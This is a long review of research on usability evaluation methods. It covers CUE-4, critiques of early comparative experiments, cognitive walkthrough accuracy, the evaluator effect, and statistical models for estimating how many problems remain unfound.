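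Lauesen and Musgrove calculated how many problems to expect at every possible split of reports between user-test and inspection teams. Their figures add up to about 37 problems reported only by user-test teams and 31 reported only by inspection teams. The actual numbers were 39 and 34. At the most lopsided splits, they expected about two problems with unusually many reports from user-test teams and found five. They expected about three with unusually many from inspection teams and found two. They concluded that the difference was not significant, although user-test teams might have been slightly better at finding a couple of the problems.

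The 17 teams in CUE-4 had about as many misses and false alarms as chance would produce if they had all used the same method. This matters for every comparison that scores inspectors against one user test, because a second user test would probably also have missed many of the problems the inspectors missed.

The test compared only how often the two groups reported a problem, so it does not show whether a report was correct. A difficulty that an inspection team imagined counts the same as a real one that a user-test team saw. The test also had little power to detect a difference. Just over half of the 145 problems were reported by only one or two teams, and with so few reports even the most lopsided split is quite likely to occur by chance. The limit of 50 problems may also have affected the results, since seven teams reported 49 or 50 and may have left out their more doubtful findings.

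Lauesen and Musgrove did find one difference between the methods. Among the problems that only one team rated as serious enough to make a task fail, 20 came from inspection teams and 11 from user-test teams. If the methods were equivalent, user-test teams would have 11 or fewer only 3.8% of the time. Lauesen and Musgrove suggest that experts find it hard to judge how serious a problem is for an ordinary user. However, they ran this test because they had noticed the imbalance in the data, so the 3.8% is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the imbalance in advance.

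The inspectors also had the advantage of a working system. They could try to book a room on the Hotel Pennsylvania site and run into difficulties themselves, so the inspection was partly a user test with an expert as the user. Early in development there is only a mock-up, and Lauesen and Musgrove think that heuristic evaluation at that stage finds about half of users' problems and that about half of its predictions are false. A developer usually has to explain the mock-up's screens, which gives away some of what would puzzle a user. Evaluators also tend to judge the screens one at a time, and they cannot see how the system would respond to a mistake.

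The site's year in service probably also helped, because its owners had had time to fix the faults that trouble nearly everyone. Most of the remaining problems depended on particular circumstances, and Lauesen and Musgrove say that teams of both kinds worked hard to think of unusual situations a guest might be in. They believe this creativity strongly influenced what a team found, and that top teams have it whichever method they use. CUE-4 therefore shows what excellent inspectors can do with a working product, but it is much weaker evidence of what a developer would find by looking over a colleague's sketches.

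### The critique of the early experiments

In 1998 Gray and Salzman argued that the best-known experiments did not support the advice people drew from them. They examined five: the three early experiments described above, one by Nielsen (1992), and one by Nielsen and Phillips (1993). They asked whether the differences between methods were larger than chance would produce, whether the methods had caused them, whether the researchers had measured usability, and whether the results would hold elsewhere. They also checked whether the conclusions followed from the data.

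Chance was a problem in all five studies. One unusually good or bad evaluator, whom Gray and Salzman call a wildcard, can change a small group's result. Desurvire and her co-authors wrote that experts using heuristic evaluation named almost twice as many problems that caused task failure as experts using the cognitive walkthrough, but the totals were five and three, each from a group of three people. Gray and Salzman counted 57 claims in that paper that treated a difference between two numbers as real.

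They were slightly unfair to say that Jeffries and colleagues performed no statistical analyses. The Hewlett-Packard paper reports tests on the severity ratings and on the types of problem each method found. But none of these tests accounts for differences between individual evaluators, so the main objection still holds.

The Hewlett-Packard experiment also could not show that the method caused the result. Interface specialists did the heuristic evaluation at their own pace over two weeks, while software engineers used the other two inspection methods, apparently in one sitting. The specialists might have found more problems with any method. They also relied on experience rather than a short list of principles, so they were not doing heuristic evaluation in Nielsen's sense. Nielsen nevertheless cited the experiment as independent confirmation that his method was efficient.

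Gray and Salzman were most concerned about measurement validity, or whether a study measures what it claims to. Most of the experiments counted the problems that evaluators named, which adds hits and false alarms together and ignores misses. In Nielsen's experiment, 31 computer science students, 19 usability specialists and 14 specialists who also knew telephone voice systems inspected a printed dialogue from such a system. The more expert groups named more problems, but no users tried the system, so the extra problems may have been false alarms.

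In another study, a user test confirmed 17 of 40 core problems from a heuristic evaluation, a validity of 0.43. Nielsen argued that the other 23 were still usability problems, and that the test had missed them because of who took part. Gray and Salzman had some sympathy with this argument, since user tests have faults too. But they knew of only one attempt to check whether fixing such problems helped users, Bailey's MANTEL experiments, and the results were mostly negative.

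In an experiment by Nielsen and Phillips, specialists estimated how long tasks would take. The standard deviation of their estimates was between 52% and 108% of the mean, compared with 17% for the times of actual users. Gray and Salzman accepted one of the experiment's conclusions, that analysts are better at comparing two designs than at predicting a time for either one.

### The replies

According to the computer science bibliography dblp, the journal *Human-Computer Interaction* printed the critique with about 60 pages of commentary, edited by Gary Olson and Thomas Moran, and a rejoinder by Gray and Salzman. Mackay's reply, *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, welcomed the critique. She expected it to alarm some readers and others to dismiss it as a blind application of laboratory standards to research in the field. She thought no single study can rule out every error, so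 researchers need to repeat one another's work, which they rarely did. She also wanted reviewers to value papers with modest claims.

Mackay wanted researchers to measure the same thing in several ways, not just repeat studies. She gave an example from her own work on a tutoring program for a text editor. People learned the commands equally well whether the program gave advice relevant to what they were doing or used a cheaper method that gave effectively random advice. However, all but one of the participants enjoyed the relevant advice and disliked the random advice. Bailey's experiments might likewise have shown a benefit from the other fixes if he had also asked users what they thought.

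Gray and Salzman had already met some resistance before publication. An anonymous reviewer objected that they were treating practical advice in the papers' closing sections as if it were meant as a research finding. They replied that researchers may offer advice from experience as long as they label it clearly, because otherwise readers will take it for a result. Others told them that bad information was better than none, and they answered that they would rather rely on their own expert judgement than on information they knew to be bad.

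Gray and Salzman's critique did not settle how to study evaluation methods. More than a decade later, *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* described this research as in crisis, with fewer papers appearing at the main conferences. Some researchers also kept counting problems in the way Gray and Salzman had criticised. Maguire and Isherwood, for example, called heuristic evaluation the more effective method because it found more problems, although users confirmed only about a tenth of them.

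### Which findings survive

The five experiments provide little reliable evidence about which method is better. Gray and Salzman thought that nothing could safely be concluded from the one by Desurvire and her co-authors, and that the Hewlett-Packard study would have been useful as a case study of one company's choices. They rated the IBM experiment highest and considered its result in favour of user testing suggestive. They were willing to apply its findings to other mixed teams of users, developers and specialists, but not to specialists alone.

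The finding that inspectors miss problems is much more robust, because it does not depend on comparing the averages of two small groups. If a participant gets stuck on something that no inspector reported, the inspection missed it, whoever the inspectors were. The proportion they miss is less certain, but comparisons that matched the inspectors' list of problems with the list from user testing give fairly similar results. The first three columns of figures show the share of all the problems found that came from each source.

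| Comparison | Both methods | Inspection only | User test only | Thoroughness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maguire and Isherwood | 9% | 81% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Hvannberg and colleagues (EducaNext) | 29% | 48% | 23% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Bailey's three pooled studies | 36% | 43% | 21% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Hasan, Morris and Probets | 18% | 72% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| CUE-4 | 50% | 23% | 27% | 0.65 | 0.68 |

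In each row, the inspectors missed about a third to a half of the problems that user tests found. The leading professionals in CUE-4 did only a little better on this measure than the students who inspected EducaNext. However, the professionals faced a harder standard, because nine separate user tests had more chances to find problems they had missed.

Validity varies far more, from 0.10 to 0.68, and much of that variation is probably due to differences between the user tests. Nine teams with their own tasks and participants could confirm many more predictions than Maguire and Isherwood could with a single set of tasks. But incomplete tests do not explain all the false alarms, because more than half of the EducaNext predictions were not confirmed in a test designed around them.

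All of these scores also come from groups of inspectors whose lists the researchers combined, so a company that hires one evaluator should expect to find fewer problems. At Hewlett-Packard, the four specialists reported 105 problems between them, but none of them found more than 42.

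## How well cognitive walkthroughs predict user problems

Because a cognitive walkthrough simulates a user, its predictions depend on what the analyst assumes that user knows. A few studies have compared these simulations with what real people did.

### The theory behind the questions

Cognitive walkthroughs are based on CE+, a theory Polson and Lewis published in 1990. According to CE+, people exploring a new system tend to pick a control whose label resembles what they are trying to do (label-following). They may go wrong if they never form the goal that the next action serves, or if another control looks more promising.

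A user can also lose a goal too early. *Applying Cognitive Walkthroughs to More Complex User Interfaces* (Wharton, Bradford and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of someone who types a file name, feels that the job is done and forgets to press Return. Early walkthrough forms included detailed questions about such lapses, and analysts estimated how many users would have each difficulty. *Measures of User-System Interface Effectiveness* (Cuomo and Bowen, 1992) includes a completed form for starting a word processor on a Macintosh. It estimates that double-clicking the icon would not obviously match the goal for 90% of users, that 60% might be drawn to a wrong action, such as choosing "Open" from a menu, and that 30% would find double-clicking physically difficult. These figures are guesses that depend on the assumed user. Cuomo and Bowen point out that double-clicking may be obvious to people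 who already know the Macintosh.

The Builder, a program from Carnegie Mellon University for creating multimedia teaching documents, provides an example of a complete step. The assumed user knows the Macintosh but has never used the Builder, and wants to add the word "oogenesis" to a document's glossary. The correct actions are to select the word, click a button labelled "Gloss" and type a definition. One analyst answered the four questions about the second action roughly like this:

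1. Will the user be trying to bring about this effect? Yes, it is part of the task.
2. Will they see the control? Yes, the button is visible.
3. Will they recognise that it does what they want? No, because the label shortens "Glossary" to something less recognisable.
4. Will they understand the response? Yes, the word will appear in the glossary.

Because of the third answer, this analyst recorded a problem. A second analyst, who assumed much the same user, decided that people would know from experience what the button did, and recorded no problem. User tests of the Builder did not show which analyst was right, since the label is not among the confirmed predictions or the false alarms.

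### Two analysts and eight users

*A Tale of Two Critics* (Jacobsen and John, 1999) presents case studies of two analysts. One was a computer science researcher who had worked as a programmer, and the other managed a department's computers while studying software engineering part-time. Between them they had taken one course in psychology and one in interface design. Each worked alone from a 44-page specification and kept a diary. The researcher reported 46 problems after 22 hours of analysis, and the manager reported seven after 25 hours. Only three problems were on both lists.

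Eight people then tried the finished program, and five evaluators identified 103 problems from the recordings. Jacobsen and John set aside 51 that the analysts could not have foreseen, such as bugs and difficulties with features that had changed since the specification. Of the remaining 52, the programmer missed 45 and the manager missed all 52.

The programmer's thoroughness was therefore 7/52, or 0.13. It falls to 0.06 if only precise matches count, because four of the seven hits were vague. His validity is harder to determine because only 14 of his 46 predictions could be checked, mainly because the developers had changed the relevant features or not built them yet. Six of the 14 were right, two were false alarms, and six concerned functions that no user tried. Validity was 0.75 if those last six are excluded, or 0.43 if they count as false alarms. The manager made one checkable prediction,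 and it was a false alarm.

The problems the programmer correctly predicted were also minor. None of them made a user give up or spend three minutes failing to reach a goal.

These scores are far below those for heuristic evaluation, but the comparison is unfair because the walkthrough scores came from single novices with a document, while the heuristic evaluation scores came from groups, usually inspecting a working product. Nineteen of the 52 problems were also hard to predict because they concerned things that neither the specification nor the program included, such as a text search. The programmer still missed at least 26 of the other 33. The choice of test tasks does not explain the result either. In a first round with four users, whose tasks matched the analysts' tasks poorly, he missed at least 90% of the predictable problems. After Jacobsen and John revised the tasks and added four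 more users, the figure was 87%.

The method's developers had reported much better results in 1990. According to Cuomo and Bowen, four evaluators walked through two tasks on four interfaces to a mail system. The developers concluded that a group could detect almost half of the problems a full user test would reveal. They were testing the kind of simple system they had designed the method for, and counting what several people found together. The method's performance probably ranges between their result and the Builder result, depending heavily on the system and the analysts.

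### Findings concentrated in one stage

Cuomo and Bowen, of the American research organisation MITRE, used a prototype for scheduling military airspace to study what kinds of problem the walkthrough finds. One evaluator checked the prototype against published guidelines, two did separate heuristic evaluations, and a pair that included one of the designers did a walkthrough. After grouping similar reports, Cuomo and Bowen counted 47 types of problem from the guidelines, 32 from heuristic evaluation and 24 from the walkthrough. The walkthrough took eight and a half hours, while each heuristic evaluator needed less than three.

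They sorted the problems by the seven stages in Donald Norman's model of what people do at a computer: setting a goal, forming an intention, working out which action will achieve it, carrying out that action, perceiving the result, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. Almost all of the walkthrough's findings fell in the third stage, working out the action. It found only one type of problem in the last three stages combined, where a scheduler might choose the right command but be unable to tell whether it had worked. The other two methods were also weak in those late stages, though they covered more of the stages overall.

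In a 1994 article, Cuomo and Bowen compared the predictions of three inspection methods with the results of a user test. They found that the cognitive walkthrough was the best at predicting difficulties that users noticeably had.

The Builder study shows a similar concentration, even though the analysts used a later version of the method with a separate question about the system's response. Of the 30 problems they found by answering the four questions, 19 came from the third, whether users would connect the control with their goal, and only two came from the fourth, about the response.

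Judging one action at a time also makes it easy to miss that a task is too long. The programmer kept meeting the same short sequences of actions, so he invented a shorthand that saved him from analysing 117 nearly identical actions. Jacobsen and John suggest that he had come across a usability problem without recognising it, because users would have to perform all those actions too.

### Does the method add anything to reading the specification?

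Analysts also find problems before they start a walkthrough. The programmer found six while reading the specification. Of his 46 problems, 20 did not come from answering the questions about any particular action, nor did three of the manager's seven. Counting everything an analyst reports therefore credits the method with problems that a careful reader might have noticed anyway.

John and Marks (1997), in *Tracking the effectiveness of usability evaluation methods*, included simply reading the specification as one of six methods in a case study. The others were cognitive walkthrough, heuristic evaluation, claims analysis (listing the good and bad effects a feature may have on users), GOMS (modelling the steps of a task) and user action notation (a formal way of writing down what the user and the system do). John and Marks followed the predictions through a development process and made three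 checks:

- **Predictive power:** whether user tests confirmed the predicted problems.
- **Persuasive power:** how many of the problems led developers to change the code.
- **Design-change effectiveness:** how the changed versions fared in new user tests.

The last two checks matter because developers may ignore a correct prediction, or respond with a change that doesn't help. Wharton and colleagues describe a team that proposed simplifying one task without realising that the change would remove functions needed for other tasks. John and Marks concluded that predictive methods were less effective than people in their field would like. They studied a single project, so their result is only weak evidence of how the six methods would rank elsewhere.

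### The path, the user and the reasoning

A walkthrough can fail because the analyst follows the wrong path, imagines the wrong user or reasons badly about a step. Jacobsen and John traced each missed problem through the analysts' notes to see where the prediction went wrong. They gave 114 explanations for the programmer's 45 misses, because the same action often came up several times, and 53 for the manager's 52 misses.

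| Why the analyst missed the problem | Programmer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| No task covered that use of the program | 20 (18%) | 24 (45%) |
| The analyst left questions about the action unanswered | 25 (22%) | 7 (13%) |
| The analyst reported a different problem with the action | 33 (29%) | 2 (4%) |
| The analyst wrongly judged that users would manage | 22 (19%) | 5 (9%) |
| The problem was too general to belong to one action | 7 (6%) | 10 (19%) |
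| The list of actions was wrong or incomplete, or left out another route | 7 (6%) | 5 (9%) |

The assumed correct path mattered surprisingly little, since only three of the 167 explanations were that users took a reasonable route the analyst had not considered. Choosing the wrong tasks mattered far more, especially for the manager. He took 11 short tasks, such as locking a frame, from the headings of the specification, and they covered 17 of the 74 uses of the program that Jacobsen and John identified. The programmer, who recreated pages from a sample teaching document, covered 41. The manager was following the method's guide, which suggests requirements as a source of tasks. The Usability BoK, a reference site for practitioners, notes that all the sources the guide suggests are second-hand.

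The assumed user is harder to separate from the analyst's reasoning. Both analysts described the user in only a sentence or so, and Jacobsen and John suspect that the analysts filled the gaps with their own experience. They note that the programmer had written down six of his 26 walkthrough problems as difficulties before he reached the relevant steps. This is weak evidence, since he may have spotted real faults early, but other evaluators have reported similar trouble. In Hornbæk and Frøkjær's *Two psychology-based usability inspection techniques studied in a diary experiment* (2004), three of 20 evaluators found it hard to put themselves in the user's place. One had spent hours studying a shopping site that customers would expect to learn in minutes.

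A wrong assumption can also hide a problem completely. Wharton and colleagues watched a team analyse how a user would load a file that was slow to load. The team listed waiting as one of the user's goals, so they expected the user to wait and did not notice that the program gave no clear sign that waiting was necessary.

The two Builder analysts reasoned differently even with the same path and nearly the same user. In the 14 uses of the program that their tasks had in common, the programmer found eight problems and the manager four, but only one was the same. The manager mostly pasted stock answers from the guide, and all 37 of his positive answers to the fourth question were identical. The programmer wrote specific answers but seems to have grown tired. On average he left 11% of actions blank in the first third of a task and 63% in the last third. He also tended to miss further problems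 with an action once he had found one. For example, he predicted that nobody would look in the Edit menu for the command to add a page, but missed that the command had no keyboard shortcut, which annoyed a user.

### Attempts to repair the method

The manager's case tested advice from the programmer, who had read widely about walkthroughs and found the theoretical papers confusing. He suggested that future analysts read only the practical guide. The manager did so and found the method easy to understand, but he gave little thought to which tasks to choose, a concern the programmer had learned from his other reading. Jacobsen and John rejected the advice, though with only one analyst on each side, they could not rule out that the two simply differed in ability.

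They proposed five other changes, none of which they tested:

- Start with realistic tasks, then check them against a list of the program's features and fill the gaps.
- Imagine several different users instead of one.
- Describe them in as much detail as characters in a novel, so that analysts are less likely to substitute themselves.
- After finding a problem, ask whether it affects other parts of the system.
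- Have people with different backgrounds do the walkthrough together.

The programmer's results suggest that better tasks would not be enough, because he covered more than half of the program and still missed most of the problems. He also tried to improve the walkthrough by adding a task that involved making mistakes and undoing them. He predicted trouble at 20% of its actions, compared with 9% and 12% in his first two tasks. Jacobsen and John do not report whether users had more trouble there.

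Other changes were meant to make the method less tedious. Hornbæk and Frøkjær recount that its developers cut the original nine questions to four, and that a later "streamlined" version has only two. Shorter forms might have kept the programmer going, but they also give analysts less help in thinking about the user. A team studied by Wharton and colleagues answered the questions informally, without the forms, for its last task. The members found this more successful, perhaps because they had already practised with the forms. Wharton and colleagues still wanted a specialist to choose the tasks and a second method for evaluating the whole system.

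Hornbæk and Frøkjær compared the walkthrough with a looser method of their own, in which evaluators work through typical tasks with five metaphors for human thinking in mind. One metaphor compares habits to a landscape worn down by water. Twenty computer science students each evaluated two shopping sites, one with each method. They found an average of 9.0 problems using the walkthrough and 11.8 using the metaphors.

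More reports could just mean more false alarms, so Hornbæk and Frøkjær also compared the results with 207 problems from think-aloud tests of a range of shopping sites. Their figures imply that the walkthrough reports matched about 34% of these problems and the metaphor reports about 41%. Many of the 207 problems came from other sites, so neither figure measures thoroughness. One possible reason for the gap comes from the diaries, in which four evaluators complained that none of the walkthrough's questions helped them notice a missing function. For instance, one site did not let customers enter a Danish address, so there was no correct action to analyse.

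## Why inspectors disagree, and what adding more of them does

The two Builder analysts applied the same method to the same specification but reported only three problems in common. Usability researchers use the term "evaluator effect" when people who evaluate the same system with the same method report markedly different problems. The usual measure is any-two agreement, the number of problems two evaluators share divided by the number of distinct problems they report in total. The Builder analysts reported 46 and 7 problems, so their agreement was 3 / (46 + 7 − 3), or 6%. With more than two evaluators, researchers average the figure over every pair.

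*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed 11 studies of cognitive walkthroughs, heuristic evaluation and think-aloud tests. Average agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and none of the three methods was consistently better than the others. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, on both simple and complex systems, and about both cosmetic and severe problems.

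### Disagreement about the same recordings

Inspectors have to imagine what users will do, so we should expect some disagreement. But people who watch real users disagree too. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyse recordings of the same four test sessions. Together they detected 93 problems. Only 20% of these were detected by all four evaluators, and 46% were detected by just one.

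Severe problems were harder to overlook. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a shorter paper by the same researchers, reports that 41% of the severe problems were detected by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. The evaluators also disagreed about which problems were severe. Each picked the ten worst from the full set of 93, and no problem was picked by all four.

Sauro, Atkins and colleagues got very similar results in *Is What You See What You Get?*, using 16 recordings of people looking for a flight on the United Airlines website. Their four evaluators' experience ranged from about a hundred test sessions watched to more than ten thousand. Of the 38 problems they found, 18% were on all four lists and 47% were on only one. Average agreement was 41%.

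Evaluators agree more when they watch the same participants. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 agreement figures from published and unpublished studies. The median was 27% overall and 59% where evaluators had watched the same participants. Sauro and colleagues later added two figures of about 30% to the second group and wrote that its average had fallen from 59% to 48%. This overstates the drop, because 59% was a median and the mean of the original figures for those studies was already about 51%.

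These results make user tests a less reliable standard for scoring inspections. If only one person analyses the user test, a prediction may count as a false alarm only because that person missed the problem. Hertzum and Jacobsen consider it highly questionable to treat a think-aloud study with one evaluator as an authoritative list of an interface's problems. The dissertation *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* simulated evaluators working in groups, and adding a second evaluator led to a 34% increase in the number of severe problems found.

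### Where the disagreement comes from

Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the disagreement to vague methods. The methods give evaluators little help in working out what users want to do, so evaluators choose different tasks, as the Builder analysts did. Loose procedures also encourage anchoring, where evaluators stick too closely to a starting point such as their own experience. One evaluator watching the United Airlines recordings reported that it was unclear why the site recommended certain flights, although no participant had mentioned this.

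The definition of a problem is also vague, so almost anything can qualify. After merging the lists into 61 items, Sauro and colleagues discarded 23 as design suggestions or harmless observations. One discarded observation was that a participant added a second traveller late in the booking but completed the task without trouble. If the researchers had kept those 23 items, agreement would have been about 36%.

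A list of heuristics does not seem to make evaluators much more uniform. Cockton and Woolrych used criteria from the training materials to check whether the heuristics their analysts cited fitted the problems the analysts predicted. In 69% of cases, the heuristics did not fit. Cockton and Woolrych suspect that the analysts often spotted a problem by common sense and then looked for a heuristic to justify it. Thoroughness depended mostly on the analysts' skill.

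### Deciding which reports match

Agreement also depends on who decides whether two reports describe the same problem. Musgrove had to decide this repeatedly while sorting the 17 teams' reports on the hotel website in CUE-4. One report described unreadable black text on a dark green background, and another described similar text on a different screen. Musgrove counted these as one problem because a careful developer who learned of either would fix both, but someone else could reasonably have counted two.

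Together, such choices have a large effect on the results. Musgrove's list had 145 problems, 37% of which were each reported by only one team. The organisers of CUE-4 counted 340 different issues in the same 17 evaluations, and 60% of those were each reported by only one team.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) asked 50 novice evaluators to run user tests and then match the resulting problems, first alone and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and the evaluator effect was of similar size whoever did the matching. But the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. Similar levels of agreement can therefore be based on very different judgements about which problems match.

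Hornbæk and Frøkjær propose treating matching as a way of making sense of problems, without assuming a correct answer exists. Researchers could at least say which matching rule they used. Sauro found that only one of the studies in his collection had done so. *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* reports on 52 novices who matched the same descriptions using different techniques, and it warns that matching may be fundamentally unreliable. One technique was to ask whether the problems have similar solutions, much as Musgrove did with the dark green screens.

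### The discovery formula

If evaluators notice different problems, several of them should find more than one evaluator would alone. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) tried to predict how many more. They applied the formula for participants in a user test, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to evaluators as well, where n is the number of people and p is the average chance that one person finds a given problem. They fitted it to data from user tests of five interfaces and heuristic evaluations of six. The best-fitting values of p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.31.

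The formula can also estimate the total number of problems. Suppose single evaluators find 10 problems on average and pairs find 16. Then p is 2 − 16/10, or 0.4, and the total is 10/0.4, or 25. Nielsen and Landauer found that such estimates vary less with more evaluators or participants. With four, the standard deviation of the estimates was 21% of the number of problems observed, and with ten it was 5%.

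The calculation assumes that evaluators work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. Nielsen and Landauer knew that problems differ, but argued that this did not matter. They modelled the finding of each problem as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a steady average rate, and such processes add up to another Poisson process. This is true of the total number of reports, including repeats, but not of the number of different problems found, because repeat reports of an obvious problem do not increase that number.

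Suppose each evaluator has a 0.5 chance of finding each problem in one half of the set and a 0.02 chance of finding each problem in the other half. The average chance, p, is 0.26.

| Evaluators | Easy half found | Hard half found | All problems found | Formula's prediction with p = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 53% | 78% |
| 20 | 100% | 33% | 67% | over 99% |
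| 46 | 100% | 61% | 80% | over 99% |

The first five evaluators find nearly all of the easy half of the problems, and most new reports after that repeat old ones. The formula predicts that six evaluators will find 80% of the problems, but it actually takes 46. If each evaluator has no chance of finding a particular problem, the formula gives a zero chance of finding it with any number of evaluators.

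Real problems are unequal in this way. Schmettow devised a statistical test for unequal detection probabilities and found them in most of the data sets he examined. Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues, in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices*, show how much this can change the estimated number of problems. In one of their examples, an office system that Nielsen and Landauer had also used, 15 participants had 145 problems. Three methods that treat all problems as equally easy to find give estimated totals between 156 and 184, which would mean the test had found most of the problems. Two methods that allow for differences give 382 and 449, which would mean it had found about a third.

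The higher estimates are more believable, since 76 of the 145 problems affected only one participant. In simulations by Vandewalle and colleagues, the 95% confidence intervals from the first three methods contained the true total at most 34% of the time on average, compared with more than 90% for the other two. But the simulations drew their problems from the same distribution that the two better methods assume, which gave those methods an advantage. The office system also seemed to have more rare problems than any simulated system.

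Undiscovered problems also make p look too high, especially in small groups. Law and Hvannberg, in *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, tested a platform for exchanging teaching materials with 17 people in four language groups. The three English-speaking participants had an average p of 0.40 when measured against the problems their own group found, but only 0.08 when measured against the 88 problems found across all four groups.

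### More analysts, more false alarms

Nielsen and Landauer estimated that up to 16 heuristic evaluators would be worth their cost in a medium-sized project, but their formula has no term for false alarms. Cockton and Woolrych had a list of users' actual problems, so they could calculate thoroughness, validity and effectiveness as they added 18 analysts one by one. Thoroughness rose and then levelled off, while validity fell. Effectiveness peaked at seven analysts, stayed the same at eight and then declined slightly.

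This happens because a merged list includes everything that anyone reported. A single analyst can add a hit, but can also add a false alarm, even about a feature that all the others considered and rightly dismissed. The real problems eventually run out, but there are usually many more features that someone might wrongly suspect.

Suppose a system has 20 real problems, each of which an analyst has a 0.3 chance of reporting, and 100 harmless features, each with a 0.05 chance of causing a false alarm. One analyst can expect six hits and five false alarms, for an effectiveness of about 0.16. Six analysts together can expect about 18 hits and 26 false alarms, and effectiveness rises to 0.35. Eighteen analysts can expect to find nearly all the real problems but raise about 60 false alarms, and effectiveness falls to 0.25. The best number of analysts depends on these probabilities, so Cockton and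 Woolrych's peak at seven is not a general rule.

Dropping every prediction that only one analyst made can make the results worse. Cockton and Woolrych had 13 such predictions, of which nine were false alarms and four were hits. They report that removing them would have lowered validity as well as thoroughness. Validity could fall only if the remaining predictions were right less often than four times in 13, so agreement between analysts was a poor sign of accuracy. Cockton and Woolrych think it is safer for the analysts to meet and agree on a list, though a group can also reject a real problem or keep a false one. Meetings also take time, which reduces the savings that made inspection attractive.

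### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists have a similar difficulty when they estimate a population from the animals they happen to catch. In capture-recapture, they mark the animals in one catch and count how many turn up in a second. The same reasoning can be applied to Lauesen and Musgrove's counts from CUE-4. The inspection teams reported 106 problems, including 72 of the 111 from user tests, or 65%. If they also found 65% of all the problems on the site, the total is:

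106 × 111 / 72 ≈ 163

The teams reported 145 problems between them, so about 18 remain unseen.

A second method, by the statistician Anne Chao, uses only the rarest findings. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain that species which turn up in many samples carry almost no information about those that never turn up. In CUE-4, 54 problems had a report from exactly one team and 19 from exactly two. The estimate takes three steps:

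1. An eighteenth team could expect to add about 54/17, or 3.2, new problems to the list.
2. For the problems with one report, the average chance that any given team would report them is about (2 × 19) / (16 × 54), or 0.044.
3. Problems with no reports should be at least as hard to find on average. For 3.2 of them to turn up at a rate of 0.044 or less, there must be at least 3.2/0.044, or about 72.

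Written as a single formula, with T for the number of teams:

Unseen problems ≥ ((T − 1)/T) × (reported once)² / (2 × reported twice)

This puts the total at 217 or more. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 180 to 292.

The first estimate is lower because capture-recapture assumes that inspectors were as likely to find a problem that user tests missed as one that user tests found. But both methods tend to find obvious problems and miss obscure ones. Of the 72 shared problems, 63 were reported by at least three teams, so the 65% mainly reflects success with fairly easy problems. Chao's method allows for differences in difficulty, but it still gives a lower bound, which is close to the true number only if the rare problems are about equally hard to find.

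Both estimates also depend on which reports are judged to describe the same problem. If Musgrove had decided that ten of the problems reported only once were really five matching pairs, the list would have shrunk to 140 and Chao's estimate to about 178. The organisers' list would give a higher estimate. On that list, 205 issues were each reported by only one team. At most 126 were reported by exactly two, because nine of the other 135 were reported by more than half the teams. Even if all 126 were reported by exactly two teams, Chao's estimate would be nearly 500.

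False alarms distort the totals too. Inspection teams made 30 of the 54 single reports, and neither method can distinguish a rare problem from a false alarm. The 72 unseen problems may therefore include some that no guest would have.

Neither method can detect a problem that no team had any chance of finding. If every team testing the hotel's website stopped at the confirmation screen, none would find a booking error that appeared only when the guest arrived at the front desk. Such errors would not change the number of problems reported once or twice, so the estimates would be the same whether the site had one or fifty. Evaluators with the same training may all miss the same problems, as may repeated runs of one language model, and the list of reported problems can stop growing while those remain.

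## Which problems inspectors miss or invent, and why

When trained evaluators all miss the same problem, or all report one that users never have, chance is probably not the reason. In *Understanding inspection methods*, Cockton and Woolrych (2001) examined the errors of 99 analysts to look for the causes.

### Ninety-nine analysts and a drawing editor

The analysts worked in groups on a heuristic evaluation of the drawing tools in PowerPoint 4.0. For each problem they predicted, they filled in a form with a description of the problem, the difficulties it would cause, the context in which it would arise, and its assumed cause in the design. The form made it easier to merge the groups' lists and match them with the problems users had.

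Cockton and Woolrych then ran user tests with tasks meant to provoke every predicted problem, an approach they later called falsification testing. They found that 65% of the predictions were false. A later paper by Cockton and colleagues gives the study's validity as 31%, not the 35% this implies, and does not explain the difference.

### Noticing a problem and judging it

To explain the errors, Cockton and Woolrych divided inspection into two steps. In discovery, an inspector notices a possible problem. In analysis, the inspector decides whether it would trouble users, and confirms or eliminates it.

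| | Inspector never notices it | Inspector notices and eliminates it | Inspector notices and confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users have trouble with it | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Users have no trouble with it | No effect | Correct dismissal | False alarm |

A false alarm always involves a mistake in analysis, but an inspector can miss a problem either by not noticing it or by wrongly dismissing it. Suppose a system has 20 real problems, and an inspector notices 12 of them along with 30 harmless features. If the inspector reports all 42, thoroughness is 12/20, or 0.60, and validity is 12/42, or 0.29. If the inspector analyzes them more carefully and rules out 20 of the harmless features but also two real problems, validity rises to 0.50 and thoroughness falls to 0.50. Better analysis cannot recover the eight problems that the inspector never noticed.

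The two steps also draw on knowledge in different ways. Cockton and colleagues studied this in their inspections of the local transport website, where the longer report form also asked the analysts, final-year students, how they had found each problem. The researchers distinguished four ways of discovering problems:

- Scanning means looking over the screens without a plan, which takes hardly any knowledge.
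- Searching means going through the product section by section, which takes some knowledge of the product.
- Goal playing means trying to achieve something a user might want, which takes knowledge of users and their world. One group tried to buy a ticket with an incorrect credit card number and got no warning that the number was wrong.
- Method following means working through the steps of a task, such as planning a journey, which takes knowledge of the task.

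During analysis, inspectors need similar knowledge to judge the consequences of what they notice. One group that had scanned the site predicted that changes in background colour might confuse people. The colours confused none of the participants, and none mentioned them, so the group had underestimated how well people cope with small inconsistencies. Another group dropped a suspected problem because it delayed users by only a few seconds, which would matter little to someone who then found the information they wanted.

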